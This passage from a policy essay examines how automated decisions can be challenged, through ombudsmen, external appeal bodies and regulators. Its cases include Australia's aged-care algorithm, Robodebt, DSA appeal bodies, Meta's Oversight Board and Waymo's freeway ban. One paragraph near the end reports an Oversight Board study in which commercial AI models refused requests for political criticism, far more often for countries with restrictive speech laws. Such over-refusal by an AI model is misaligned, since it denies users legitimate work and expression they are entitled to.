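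The 22,000 assessments were therefore evidence for a different use of the tool from the one the department adopted. Also, fewer than 3% of participants (fewer than about 660 people) completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because assessors used those questionnaires only for people who met certain criteria, which is reasonable but leaves less data about people with those problems.

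A critic in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that the tool combines 11 validated measures, and that their errors compound. Validating each measure separately therefore doesn't validate the tool as a whole. If each measure were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. This figure overstates the problem, because assessors don't use all 11 with everyone and a small error in one measure may not change the classification.

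### 989 requests for review

People who disagree with their classification have 28 days to ask the department to review it. By March 2026, 989 people had done so, according to SBS News. Under the old system, there were 170 requests in all of 2024–25 by Liao's count and 178 by SBS's. If the 989 arrived in the five months to the end of March, the monthly rate rose 13- or 14-fold. Publicity may explain some of the rise, and the number of assessments may also have changed, so the rise is a better measure of dissatisfaction than of error.

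By early June the department had finished with 606 of the requests. Liao gives the outcomes, which account for 541 of them.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed the decision in 59% of the 224 requests in which they are known to have either upheld or changed it. This is a better guide than the overall overturn rate of 22% to what happened when somebody looked at a case, though it can't be applied to people who never asked for a review. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret, because some people may have received a new assessment in the meantime and others may have given up or died.

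The review was in-house, and the reviewers had limited discretion. The department told assessors that the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and don't allow any classification other than the algorithm's. A reviewer applying the same rules could correct Ines's tick for the stairs but presumably couldn't waive a deduction built into the formula.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

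In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the aged care assessment tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was not examining the algorithm itself, which critics found absurd. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review. Laura Davy, a university lecturer, argued in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the government should stop using the algorithm until the investigation ended. The Ombudsman had no power to order a halt, and the tool stayed in use.

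The report came out on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme. The first was to publish the algorithms and business rules, explain decisions in plain language and let people have them reviewed. The second was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making.

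The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. The official noted in the same email that the published rules covered the first two layers of the formula but left out the regression equations for the compounding factors. Both claims can be true, because the formula was simple enough for an expert to check but the department had not published all of it. The department published more on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outsiders would be able to reproduce people's results.

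In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 others from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that both the tool and the law had changed since the trials and consultations.

The Ombudsman showed that the department had no good way to correct errors in individual cases. The investigation did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often it got a case wrong. The finding is enough to address who should hold an override, since even an accurate tool will get some cases wrong, but not to decide whether the government should suspend the tool.

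### What the government did in response

The Ombudsman's main recommendation was to legislate so that delegates can replace the algorithm's result when it is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this, the usual wording when an agency neither accepts nor rejects a recommendation, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

By then the government had made some concessions. In early June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, whose rapid decline the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise as urgent. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that officials told the Senate that A$18.1 million would go to reviewing and refining the algorithm. From 29 June, delegates could return an assessment to the assessor for correction and compare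 the old and new results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a workaround that let the department avoid admitting a problem.

The workaround also gives assessors who think the result is wrong a reason to adjust the answers until the classification looks right, because they can now change the answers but not the classification. These adjustments would look like corrected typing errors, and would contaminate the data used to improve the algorithm. An override with a written reason would instead show the department where its formula fails.

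Parliament put more pressure on the government than the Ombudsman could. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight. The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to let assessors vary the algorithm's output, and the Senate passed it despite the governing Labor Party's opposition (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill still needed to pass the lower house, where Labor has a majority. Rae then promised that the government would devise its own human oversight mechanism. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

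It is hard to say how much of this the Ombudsman caused. Most of the concessions came before the report, while senators, journalists and the Ombudsman were all asking questions. Agencies normally see an ombudsman's draft before publication, so the report may have prompted the release of information on 6 October, but it did not lead to the override.

An ombudsman with the power to replace the department's individual decisions might not have obtained it either. The department maintained that the law forbade a different classification, and such an ombudsman would still have had to follow the law. Because the actual Ombudsman only makes recommendations, it was free to recommend changing the law.

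### Robodebt

The same office had investigated an automated government scheme before, with much worse results. From 2016, the Department of Human Services used tax records to find welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the records often gave only a yearly total, so the system divided it evenly across the year.

Suppose a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. His yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat him as having hidden A$500 in every fortnight he was on benefits, and would raise a debt unless he could show otherwise, often with payslips several years old. Because the government had expected the scheme to save large sums, each false debt that someone paid without dispute counted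 as a success.

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017 and reported in April. The report criticised the department's letters and the help it gave to vulnerable people, and recommended an evaluation before the scheme expanded. But it did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and it stated that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. The government could then cite the report as reassurance, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

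The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators about the scheme's legal basis. Lawyers in the welfare policy department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Ombudsman's office shared some of the responsibility because it doubted the scheme's legality but did not pursue those doubts to a public conclusion. The Commission recommended legally requiring agency heads to help with the Ombudsman's investigations. A right to see files is of little use if the agency decides which files are relevant and the investigator doesn't know what else to request.

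From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against the department in several cases, finding that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department complied with these binding rulings for the people concerned but went on averaging other people's incomes. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public and more influential. The scheme ended only after the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then, the scheme had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

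Critics often compare the aged-care tool to Robodebt. In both cases a department adopted a formula, relied on it too much and made its results hard to challenge. But Robodebt had no legal basis, so a court case could end it. The aged-care algorithm applies rules made under an Act of Parliament, so it is much harder to defeat in court and political pressure matters more. The Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt shielded the department from criticism, but in 2026 the Ombudsman publicly identified the recommendations that the department had failed to follow.

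### An ombudsman whose decisions bind

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints against companies that have a clear financial stake in their own errors. A customer must first complain to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to answer. If the customer is still unhappy, an investigator at the service gives an opinion, and either side can then ask for an ombudsman's final decision. The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable" in the circumstances, taking account of the law and the regulator's rules without being limited to them. The service could award up to £445,000 for complaints about recent events that reached it from April 2025, and the limit rises with inflation.

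Suppose an insurer's software rejects a £9,000 burglary claim and the ombudsman awards £6,000. If the policyholder accepts the award, the insurer has to pay and a court can enforce it. If she refuses, the insurer owes nothing under the decision, but she can still sue for the full amount. This arrangement suits a conflict of interest well because the insurer, which gained from the error, cannot decline the correction.

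The ombudsman does not need to understand the insurer's software to decide such a case. It can ask what the policyholder lost and what her policy covers, and an insurer that can't explain why its software flagged her claim has a weak defence. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of contesting an algorithm, at least where someone can judge the outcome without examining the software. It works less well for a credit score, because a lender may legitimately refuse a loan that would have been repaid.

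In the mid-2020s the service found for the customer in roughly a third of the complaints it resolved. American insurers reversed 95% of appealed nursing-home denials, but the two figures measure different things, because British firms had a chance to settle the complaints they expected to lose before the service ruled on them. Neither figure includes people who never complained.

The service decides complaints one at a time. It can't order the insurer to change its software for everyone, which is a matter for the Financial Conduct Authority, the industry's regulator. The service sees complaints from across the industry and can pass on patterns. The regulator's rules also require firms to look for the root causes of complaints. Customers who have the same problem but don't complain still depend on the firm or the regulator to act.

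In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to narrow the service's discretion and set a general ten-year limit on bringing complaints. The ombudsman would have to treat a firm's conduct as fair if it had complied with the regulator's relevant rules, and questions about what the rules meant could go to the regulator. Firms had complained that they could follow every rule and still lose, which is a reasonable objection, particularly when one ruling affects thousands of similar cases. But treating compliance as fairness would make protection against automated decisions depend on how specific the rules are. A rule that requires a firm to handle claims fairly would let the ombudsman judge what its software did, while a detailed rule about testing models could let a firm defend a bad outcome by showing that it ran the tests.

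### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested in 2023 that the government explore an AI ombudsman to help people harmed by AI systems. In 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill on automated decisions by public authorities, which included an independent dispute resolution service for people who wanted to challenge those decisions. It was a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without government support. The bill left the design of the service largely to ministers, and that design would have determined whether the service could bind a public authority.

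The best reason for a specialist ombudsman is technical skill. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the aged-care tool for six months without testing whether its results were right, and in 2017 it failed to expose a flaw in another method that critics could explain with simple arithmetic. An ombudsman with statisticians on staff might have rerun a sample of cases and published an error rate. A specialist could also take complaints in sectors without a suitable ombudsman, such as automated hiring.

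The case against a separate AI ombudsman is that people complain about decisions, and an AI system is often only part of a decision. In Ines's case, a human made the mistake about her stairs and a formula made the deduction. If an AI ombudsman handled only the formula, she would need to complain to two offices about one care budget, and the council could tell each office that the fault lay in the part the other handled. She might also not know that an algorithm was involved. Giving the existing ombudsmen a shared technical team would avoid these problems, but it would not help people in sectors that have no ombudsman.

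The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman cannot start an investigation without a complaint, and complaints about government departments must come through an MP. Relying on complaints works poorly for algorithms, because their errors are often invisible in a single case. The ombudsmen for Wales and Northern Ireland can investigate on their own initiative. Northern Ireland's ombudsman used this power to examine disability benefit assessments, and in 2021 found systemic maladministration that a single claimant could not easily have shown. It reached this finding partly because assessors had often not sought further evidence about claimants' conditions.

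One inquiry into a formula can cover everyone the formula affects, including people who never complain. The usual objection is that broad inquiries take staff away from individual complaints, which is true, but Robodebt gives a better reason for caution. The Ombudsman opened its 2017 investigation on its own initiative, and the investigation still went wrong because the office accepted too much of what the department told it.

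### What recommendations achieve

Agencies accept most of what ombudsmen recommend, but acceptance doesn't show that they act on it. The Commonwealth and ACT Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) reviewed 77 recommendations from reports published between July 2019 and June 2021. Agencies had accepted 73 and implemented 32. Some of the other 41 accepted recommendations may have been under way, but the gap shows why an ombudsman needs to check whether agencies follow through.

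Other compliance records are better. Australia's disability insurance agency accepted 12 of 14 recommendations about its handling of assistive technology requests and implemented all 12, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak Volume 13* (2026). English councils comply with more than 99% of the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's recommendations, so Ines would have a good chance of getting the tick corrected without anyone ordering the council to do it.

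The difference is probably in what the ombudsman asks for. An agency loses little by apologising, redoing an assessment or improving its computer system for tracking requests, and may save itself trouble. The aged-care override would have reversed a deliberate budget decision by ministers, and the department could legally decline it. Recommendations therefore seem to work well against carelessness but poorly against a policy that the deployer wants to keep, which is where a conflict of interest does the most damage.

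Ombudsmen can still make such a policy harder to defend. The Australian government has moved from insisting that the tool works to funding a review of it and promising an exceptional-circumstances route. But someone the algorithm placed too low in November 2025 will have waited 14 months when that route opens, and the government will decide which circumstances count as exceptional.

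## Outside bodies that decide individual appeals

If the council declined an ombudsman's recommendation, Ines would stay on 8 hours of care. An external appeal body would give her a ruling instead. It reviews a single decision against the evidence on record and a standard, such as a statute, a contract or the deployer's own published rules, then upholds or overturns it. Courts and tribunals work this way, as do specialised bodies for disputes too small or too urgent for a court.

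Whether such a body could really override the council depends on four features:

1. Binding force, without which the ruling is only another recommendation.
2. Access to records. Without the assessor's form, nobody outside the council can see the tick for the stairs.
3. The standard of review, meaning how ready the body is to replace the council's judgement with its own.
4. The consequence of not cooperating. A council that saves money while the case is open has a reason to send the form late or not at all.

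A body that decides an appeal afresh ("de novo" in legal terms) makes the decision it thinks is right, whatever the deployer concluded. A body that defers to the deployer overturns a decision only if it was unreasonable. Suppose Ines's doctor writes that she struggles with stairs on bad days. A reviewer deciding afresh might think she probably needs the three hours and restore them. A deferential reviewer might also think she probably needs them, but would uphold the tick if a sensible assessor could have made it.

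A reviewer that defers to the deployer overturns only clear errors, so the deployer wins every close case. If 100 people appeal, 30 of the decisions might be clearly wrong and another 25 probably wrong but not clearly so. A reviewer that decides each case afresh would overturn 55 of them, while a deferential one would overturn 30. Overturn rates therefore can't be compared directly between bodies that use different standards.

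Since 1989, American courts have generally deferred to the administrator of an employer's benefit plan if the plan gives it discretion over claims. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a company that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest, but that this does not end the deference. Judges must instead weigh the conflict as one factor among several. A judge may therefore agree that an insurer had a financial reason to refuse a patient's claim and still uphold the refusal.

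### From denial to independent reviewer

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave most Americans with private health insurance another way to appeal, called external review. It applies to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves as well as those that buy insurance. Unlike in Medicare Advantage, the patient has to request the review.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets out the steps and illustrates them with a patient who wants a 31st session of physiotherapy. Her insurer covers 30 sessions and pays for more only if it approves a treatment plan as medically necessary. If it refuses, she first appeals to the insurer, which must let her see her file and any new evidence or reasoning it relies on. If the insurer upholds the refusal, she can request external review. She can also go straight to external review if the insurer breaks the rules for handling her appeal in more than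 a trivial way.

The insurer checks that the patient's case qualifies for review. The case then goes to an independent review organisation, a private body assigned by the state or the insurer, normally by rotation or at random. The insurer has five business days to hand over the documents it considered. The patient can add evidence, which the reviewer must forward to the insurer, and the insurer may still decide to pay. If it doesn't, the reviewer decides the case afresh within 45 days, or within 72 hours if it is urgent. If the reviewer reverses the refusal, the insurer must cover the treatment immediately. State versions of the scheme must require the insurer to pay even while it challenges the ruling in court. The reviewer can also modify a denial, since the US Department of Labor's *Model Notice of Final External Review Decision* includes that option alongside upholding or overturning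 it.

An insurer that withholds its file risks losing the appeal, because the reviewer may end the review and reverse the denial if the documents don't arrive on time. The reviewer also considers the patient's medical records and her doctor's recommendation, so the insurer can't control what the reviewer learns. These rules largely answer Dessein's worry about an uninformed decision-maker who has to rely on a biased expert.

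The federal process covers disputes that involve medical judgement, but the reviewer's ruling may not contradict the plan's terms unless those terms break the law. The 31st session qualifies because the plan pays for further sessions when they are necessary. If the plan had a flat limit of 30, the reviewer could not grant another. A similar reviewer in Ines's case could disregard a software prediction of how many hours someone like her needs, but not a lawful deduction for adult children.

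### How often the reviewers disagree with insurers

Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues examined 51,394 external appeals of insurance denials in New York that closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Reviewers overturned 46.7% of the denials, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. The share overturned each year rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported.

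These cases are a harder test of in-house review than the nursing-facility denials that insurers reversed themselves. The insurers had normally reconsidered these denials and upheld them, and outside doctors still disagreed in nearly half of the cases. That is fairly strong evidence that in-house reviewers leave many errors in place, but it isn't conclusive. Bruch acknowledged that external reviewers may see information the insurer did not have. The researchers also assumed that each reversal was correct, and nobody has checked the reviewers' accuracy against a third opinion.

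Overturn rates for individual insurers ranged from about 36% at MetroPlus to 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living, with most of the large for-profit companies between 40% and 50%. An insurer's rate depends heavily on the kind of care its members need, so these figures don't rank insurers by honesty. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of the 6,469 home health care denials and 45.1% of cancer denials. Centers Plan sells long-term care plans, and People's Action (2025), an advocacy group, put the overturn rate for New York's entire managed long-term care market at 72%.

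A changing mix of cases might also explain part of the rise over time. Without home health care, the overall rate would be about 42%. But if the rates for home care and everything else had stayed constant, home care's share of cases would have had to grow by about 41 percentage points to produce the whole increase, which is hard to reconcile with its average share of 13%. Something else probably changed, such as insurers' decisions, reviewers' standards or patients' skill in choosing and presenting cases. Insurers used algorithms and AI more in these years, but the study didn't separate denials influenced by software from other denials.

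Researchers at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) pooled 51,236 cases from 2019 to 2023 in California, New York, Oregon and Washington and also found that reviewers overturned 46%. New York supplied 33,259 of the cases, or 65%, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, so the two studies largely describe the same appeals, which makes their agreement less significant.

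Reviewers in California overturned most of the insurers' denials, while those in Washington upheld more than two-thirds. Patients may bring different cases in the two states, but reviewers may also differ in how much evidence they want before they contradict an insurer. If so, a patient's chances depend partly on where she lives, even when reviewers consider each case afresh.

The same researchers examined denials of genetic tests for cancer. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports that reviewers overturned nearly one-third of 941 denials, but the rate ranged from 7.3% for melanoma tests to 54.8% for ovarian cancer tests. The researchers suggested that a high rate may mean an insurer's coverage policy has fallen behind the medical evidence. An insurer that loses more than half of its ovarian cases can still keep the policy and apply it to everyone who doesn't appeal, and fewer than 1% of patients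 exhaust their plan's appeals process. The rulings could help a regulator find bad policies, but only these four states published the data.

### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) created a second kind of appeal body. Large platforms rely heavily on automated systems to find and remove posts and to suspend accounts. Under Article 21, a user in the EU can challenge such a decision before an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. People can also challenge a platform's refusal to remove a post they reported. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its ruling.

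The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. An Article 21 ruling takes effect only if the platform agrees, so the Commission overstates the result when it describes these rulings as restoring content and accounts. The number of disputes is also tiny compared with the 165 million decisions that users had appealed to the platforms themselves since the act took effect. The platforms reversed 30% of those.

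The caseload has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that covers six platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 fell within its remit. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed post, review it afresh, and judge whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. They don't assess whether the policies themselves are good.

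Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for those twelve months gives these results:

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| A post the platform removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

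### Rulings without evidence

The centre issued almost 10,300 decisions, but the table covers fewer than 3,000 of them. In the other 7,378, the centre never received the content. If a platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Defaults made up 72% of all its rulings. Users won 88% of the time with defaults included, and 59% of the time when somebody had looked at the content. Only the lower figure is evidence of how often the platforms were wrong.

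The centre has the least evidence when a platform has removed a post or closed an account, because only the platform then has the record. These are also the cases where the user has lost the most. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. When a post is still online, the centre can open it from the link the user supplies. Its first *Transparency Report* (2025) describes reviewing live posts this way when a platform refused to send them.

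Platforms have given several reasons, and YouTube's was privacy. YouTube told Courthouse News, for *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, that the centre lacked the safeguards needed to receive user data, and that it would send nothing without a GDPR-compliant data-sharing agreement. The objection was serious, since a suspended user's posts may contain other people's personal data. The centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes by its first report, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two sides later resolved the objection by signing an agreement, and YouTube began to send content.

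Other reasons are more practical. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, or send only the user's profile text. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, said platforms often blame "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*. That explanation may be partly true. Eder, Russo and colleagues note in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to trace their own moderation decisions from start to finish or to compile an account's history.

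Another problem is that the centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, and there may not be one. Platforms closed most of the accounts in these disputes for breaching account policies, which can cover things like fake identities or automated behaviour. Such a suspension may rest on a pattern of signals that a model scored, in which case reviewers would need the signals and the score. If platforms and appeal bodies agree only on how to send posts, many automated suspensions will remain impossible to review.

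The centre sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the few suspensions it reviewed, which doesn't support the idea that platforms are hiding mistakes. The sample may be misleading, since platforms could have chosen to send the cases they expected to win. But platforms might fail to send evidence even if they had nothing to hide, because finding it takes work and losing by default has little consequence when the ruling is only advice.

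### What platforms do with the rulings

User Rights, a Berlin body that also hears Article 21 disputes, has published the clearest figures on compliance. The final outcome matched its recommendation in close to 90% of cases at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. The rate at which complainants got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok and below 7% at Meta.

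Two of the article's writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that the weak point is the platforms rather than the appeal bodies. User Rights measured both companies in the same way, so the large gap between them still deserves attention. Like the Dublin centre, User Rights was short of evidence, and it made 66% of its decisions on restricted content without the information needed for a full review.

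TikTok's record elsewhere is worse. In March 2026 a media organisation complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. Appeals Centre Europe found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. The centre sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech complaints from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the companies carried out.

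Hughes argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that the rulings still matter because they push platforms to reconsider and reveal recurring failures. The act lists carrying out such rulings as one way for a very large platform to reduce the risks it creates, which gives regulators a reason to read them. Some users benefit directly. For example, Facebook restored a Czech photographer's blurred nude three months after the photographer complained. But most people who appealed an account suspension have been told that they won by default, and their accounts stayed suspended.

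### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its own appeal body, the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The Board reviews decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on whether a particular post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. Meta should also apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context where feasible. Meta must respond to the Board's other proposals, including changes to Meta's rules, but may decline them.

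In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ruled that Facebook should remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta followed the ruling and took the video down, but it refused the recommendation to suspend the accounts.

Users can apply to the Board after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members picks a few that raise difficult questions and affect many people. In 2022 the Board received almost 1.3 million appeals and published about a dozen full decisions, roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. Meta often reverses its decision once the Board shortlists a case, which also helps users, but very few cases are shortlisted. The Board resembles a constitutional court more than an appeals service. Its influence comes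 mainly from its recommendations, and Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

The Board decides each case afresh, using Meta's policies and values and international human rights standards. Human rights law gives it grounds to criticise the policies themselves, which Appeals Centre Europe doesn't do in its rulings. The Board relies on Meta for records, and Meta promises to supply the information the Board reasonably needs, subject to legal and privacy restrictions. In 2021 the Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. If Meta doesn't answer a question, the Board can't rule against it by default, so its main response is to report publicly that Meta didn't answer.

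Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, and the trustees rather than Meta pay the Board's members. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to add more. The Board can therefore risk annoying Meta in any one case, but would find it harder to survive a lasting breach. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that a grant from the trust helped to establish Appeals Centre Europe, and Hughes was the Board's first director. The centre's low opinion of Meta's cooperation suggests that these ties have not made it reluctant to criticize Meta.

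After five years the Board acknowledged "frustrations" with its arm's-length role, according to The Star's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in five years of work* (2025). Its remit has widened a little, and it has taken up its first review of how Meta disables accounts, the subject on which Article 21 bodies receive almost no evidence.

### The Board's interest in AI

Some of the Board's AI work falls within its existing powers. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it found that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up. In September 2026 it called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", Bell (2026) reported, and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report. The Board is also researching how platforms should use language models to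 moderate posts, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

The Oversight Board has also done work on products it has no power over. In July 2026 it published a study of ten commercial AI models from six providers. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those involving countries with stronger protections for free expression, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. Bell described the study in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. In October the Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

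A study or a letter can't override a chatbot's refusal. The Oversight Board can bind Meta on individual posts because Meta agreed to this in advance, and another developer would have to make a similar commitment. The Board's method would also need to change, because a ruling on a Facebook post settles what happens to that post, while a user whose chatbot refused a request can rephrase it and get a different answer a minute later. It would usually be more useful to review the policy or training behind the refusal, but even at Meta the Board can only advise on those.

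### Which feature matters most

| Feature | External medical review | Article 21 bodies | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Binding | Advisory | Binding on the post, advisory on policy |
| Access to records | Insurer must send its file | Platforms often send nothing | Depends largely on Meta |
| Standard of review | Fresh decision within the plan's terms | Fresh look, usually under the platform's own rules | Fresh decision under Meta's rules and human rights standards |
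| If the deployer doesn't cooperate | Reviewer may reverse the denial | User may win by default, but only on paper | Board can publicise it |

All three bodies look at the case afresh and often disagree with the deployer, so the standard of review does little to explain why some of them change more than others. New York's medical reviewers overturned 47% of denials, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. The standard has more effect on what these bodies leave unchanged, since none of them can order a deployer to rewrite a lawful rule.

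Whether a ruling is binding explains much more. American medical reviewers and Appeals Centre Europe respond in almost the same way when a deployer withholds its records, by ruling against it. An insurer must then pay for the treatment, but a platform can ignore the ruling, and platforms have let the deadline pass thousands of times. Meta carries out the Oversight Board's binding rulings on posts but followed few of User Rights' recommendations. This comparison is imperfect, because a few dozen rulings a year from a body Meta designed are much easier for it to obey than thousands from bodies it didn't design. TikTok's record with User Rights also shows that a company may follow advice voluntarily, but a remedy for conflicts of interest has to work on unwilling companies.

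Making Article 21 rulings binding would restore the accounts of some users who had broken the rules, including scammers. If platforms would have won about 65% of the suspension cases on the evidence, 5,000 binding defaults would restore about 3,250 such accounts. American insurers face a milder version of this risk, since a wrongful default costs them money but rarely harms a third party. An appeal body for platforms could reduce the harm by restoring an account provisionally and letting the platform reopen the case once it produced the evidence, which would give the platform a good reason to look for it.

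## Regulators that can suspend or change a system

None of these appeal bodies could remove the deduction for adult children from the formula that sets Ines's care budget, but a regulator might. Regulators usually act on a system, or on one use of it, and leave individual cases to others. They can attach conditions to a permit or suspend it, oversee a recall, forbid a company from processing certain data, or order the company to change or delete a model.

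In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission used several of these powers against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using the technology for security for five years and delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The commission found that false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Finding that pattern required comparing many shops, so a customer whom staff followed around one shop could not have found it, even if she could prove that the software was wrong about her.

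The order did not compensate the customers whom staff had already searched or accused, just as removing the deduction would not restore the care Ines has already missed. Some regulators can also address past harm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order firms to find and compensate earlier customers.

### Waymo's cars on California's freeways

Regulators have unusually strong control over driverless cars because a company needs a permit to run them. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

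Two incidents led to the ban. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In San Francisco, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering closures where people were working.

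The same fault had already led to one restriction and one recall.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Waymo cars enter freeway construction zones; the DMV restricts them and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| June | Waymo recalls thousands of cars over the fault |
| Late July | Freeway rides begin to return |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
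| 11 November | The DMV's bar takes effect |
| 17 November | The DMV announces the bar |
| By 30 November | Waymo issues two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

The October and November counts come from Waymo's recall papers, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Sataua dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but KQED's account fits 9 November better. The DMV acted within a week of either date, much faster than any ombudsman or appeal body in the earlier sections. But the DMV took nearly six months from the first incidents in May to stop a fault that both it and Waymo knew about.

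Waymo had tried to fix the problem in between, but the summer's corrections evidently did not work. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Under California DMV rules, a company can ask the DMV to end a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, and the rules do not require the company to pass an independent test first. The DMV can therefore impose a restriction based on what other people have seen, but it relies mainly on the company when deciding whether to lift it.

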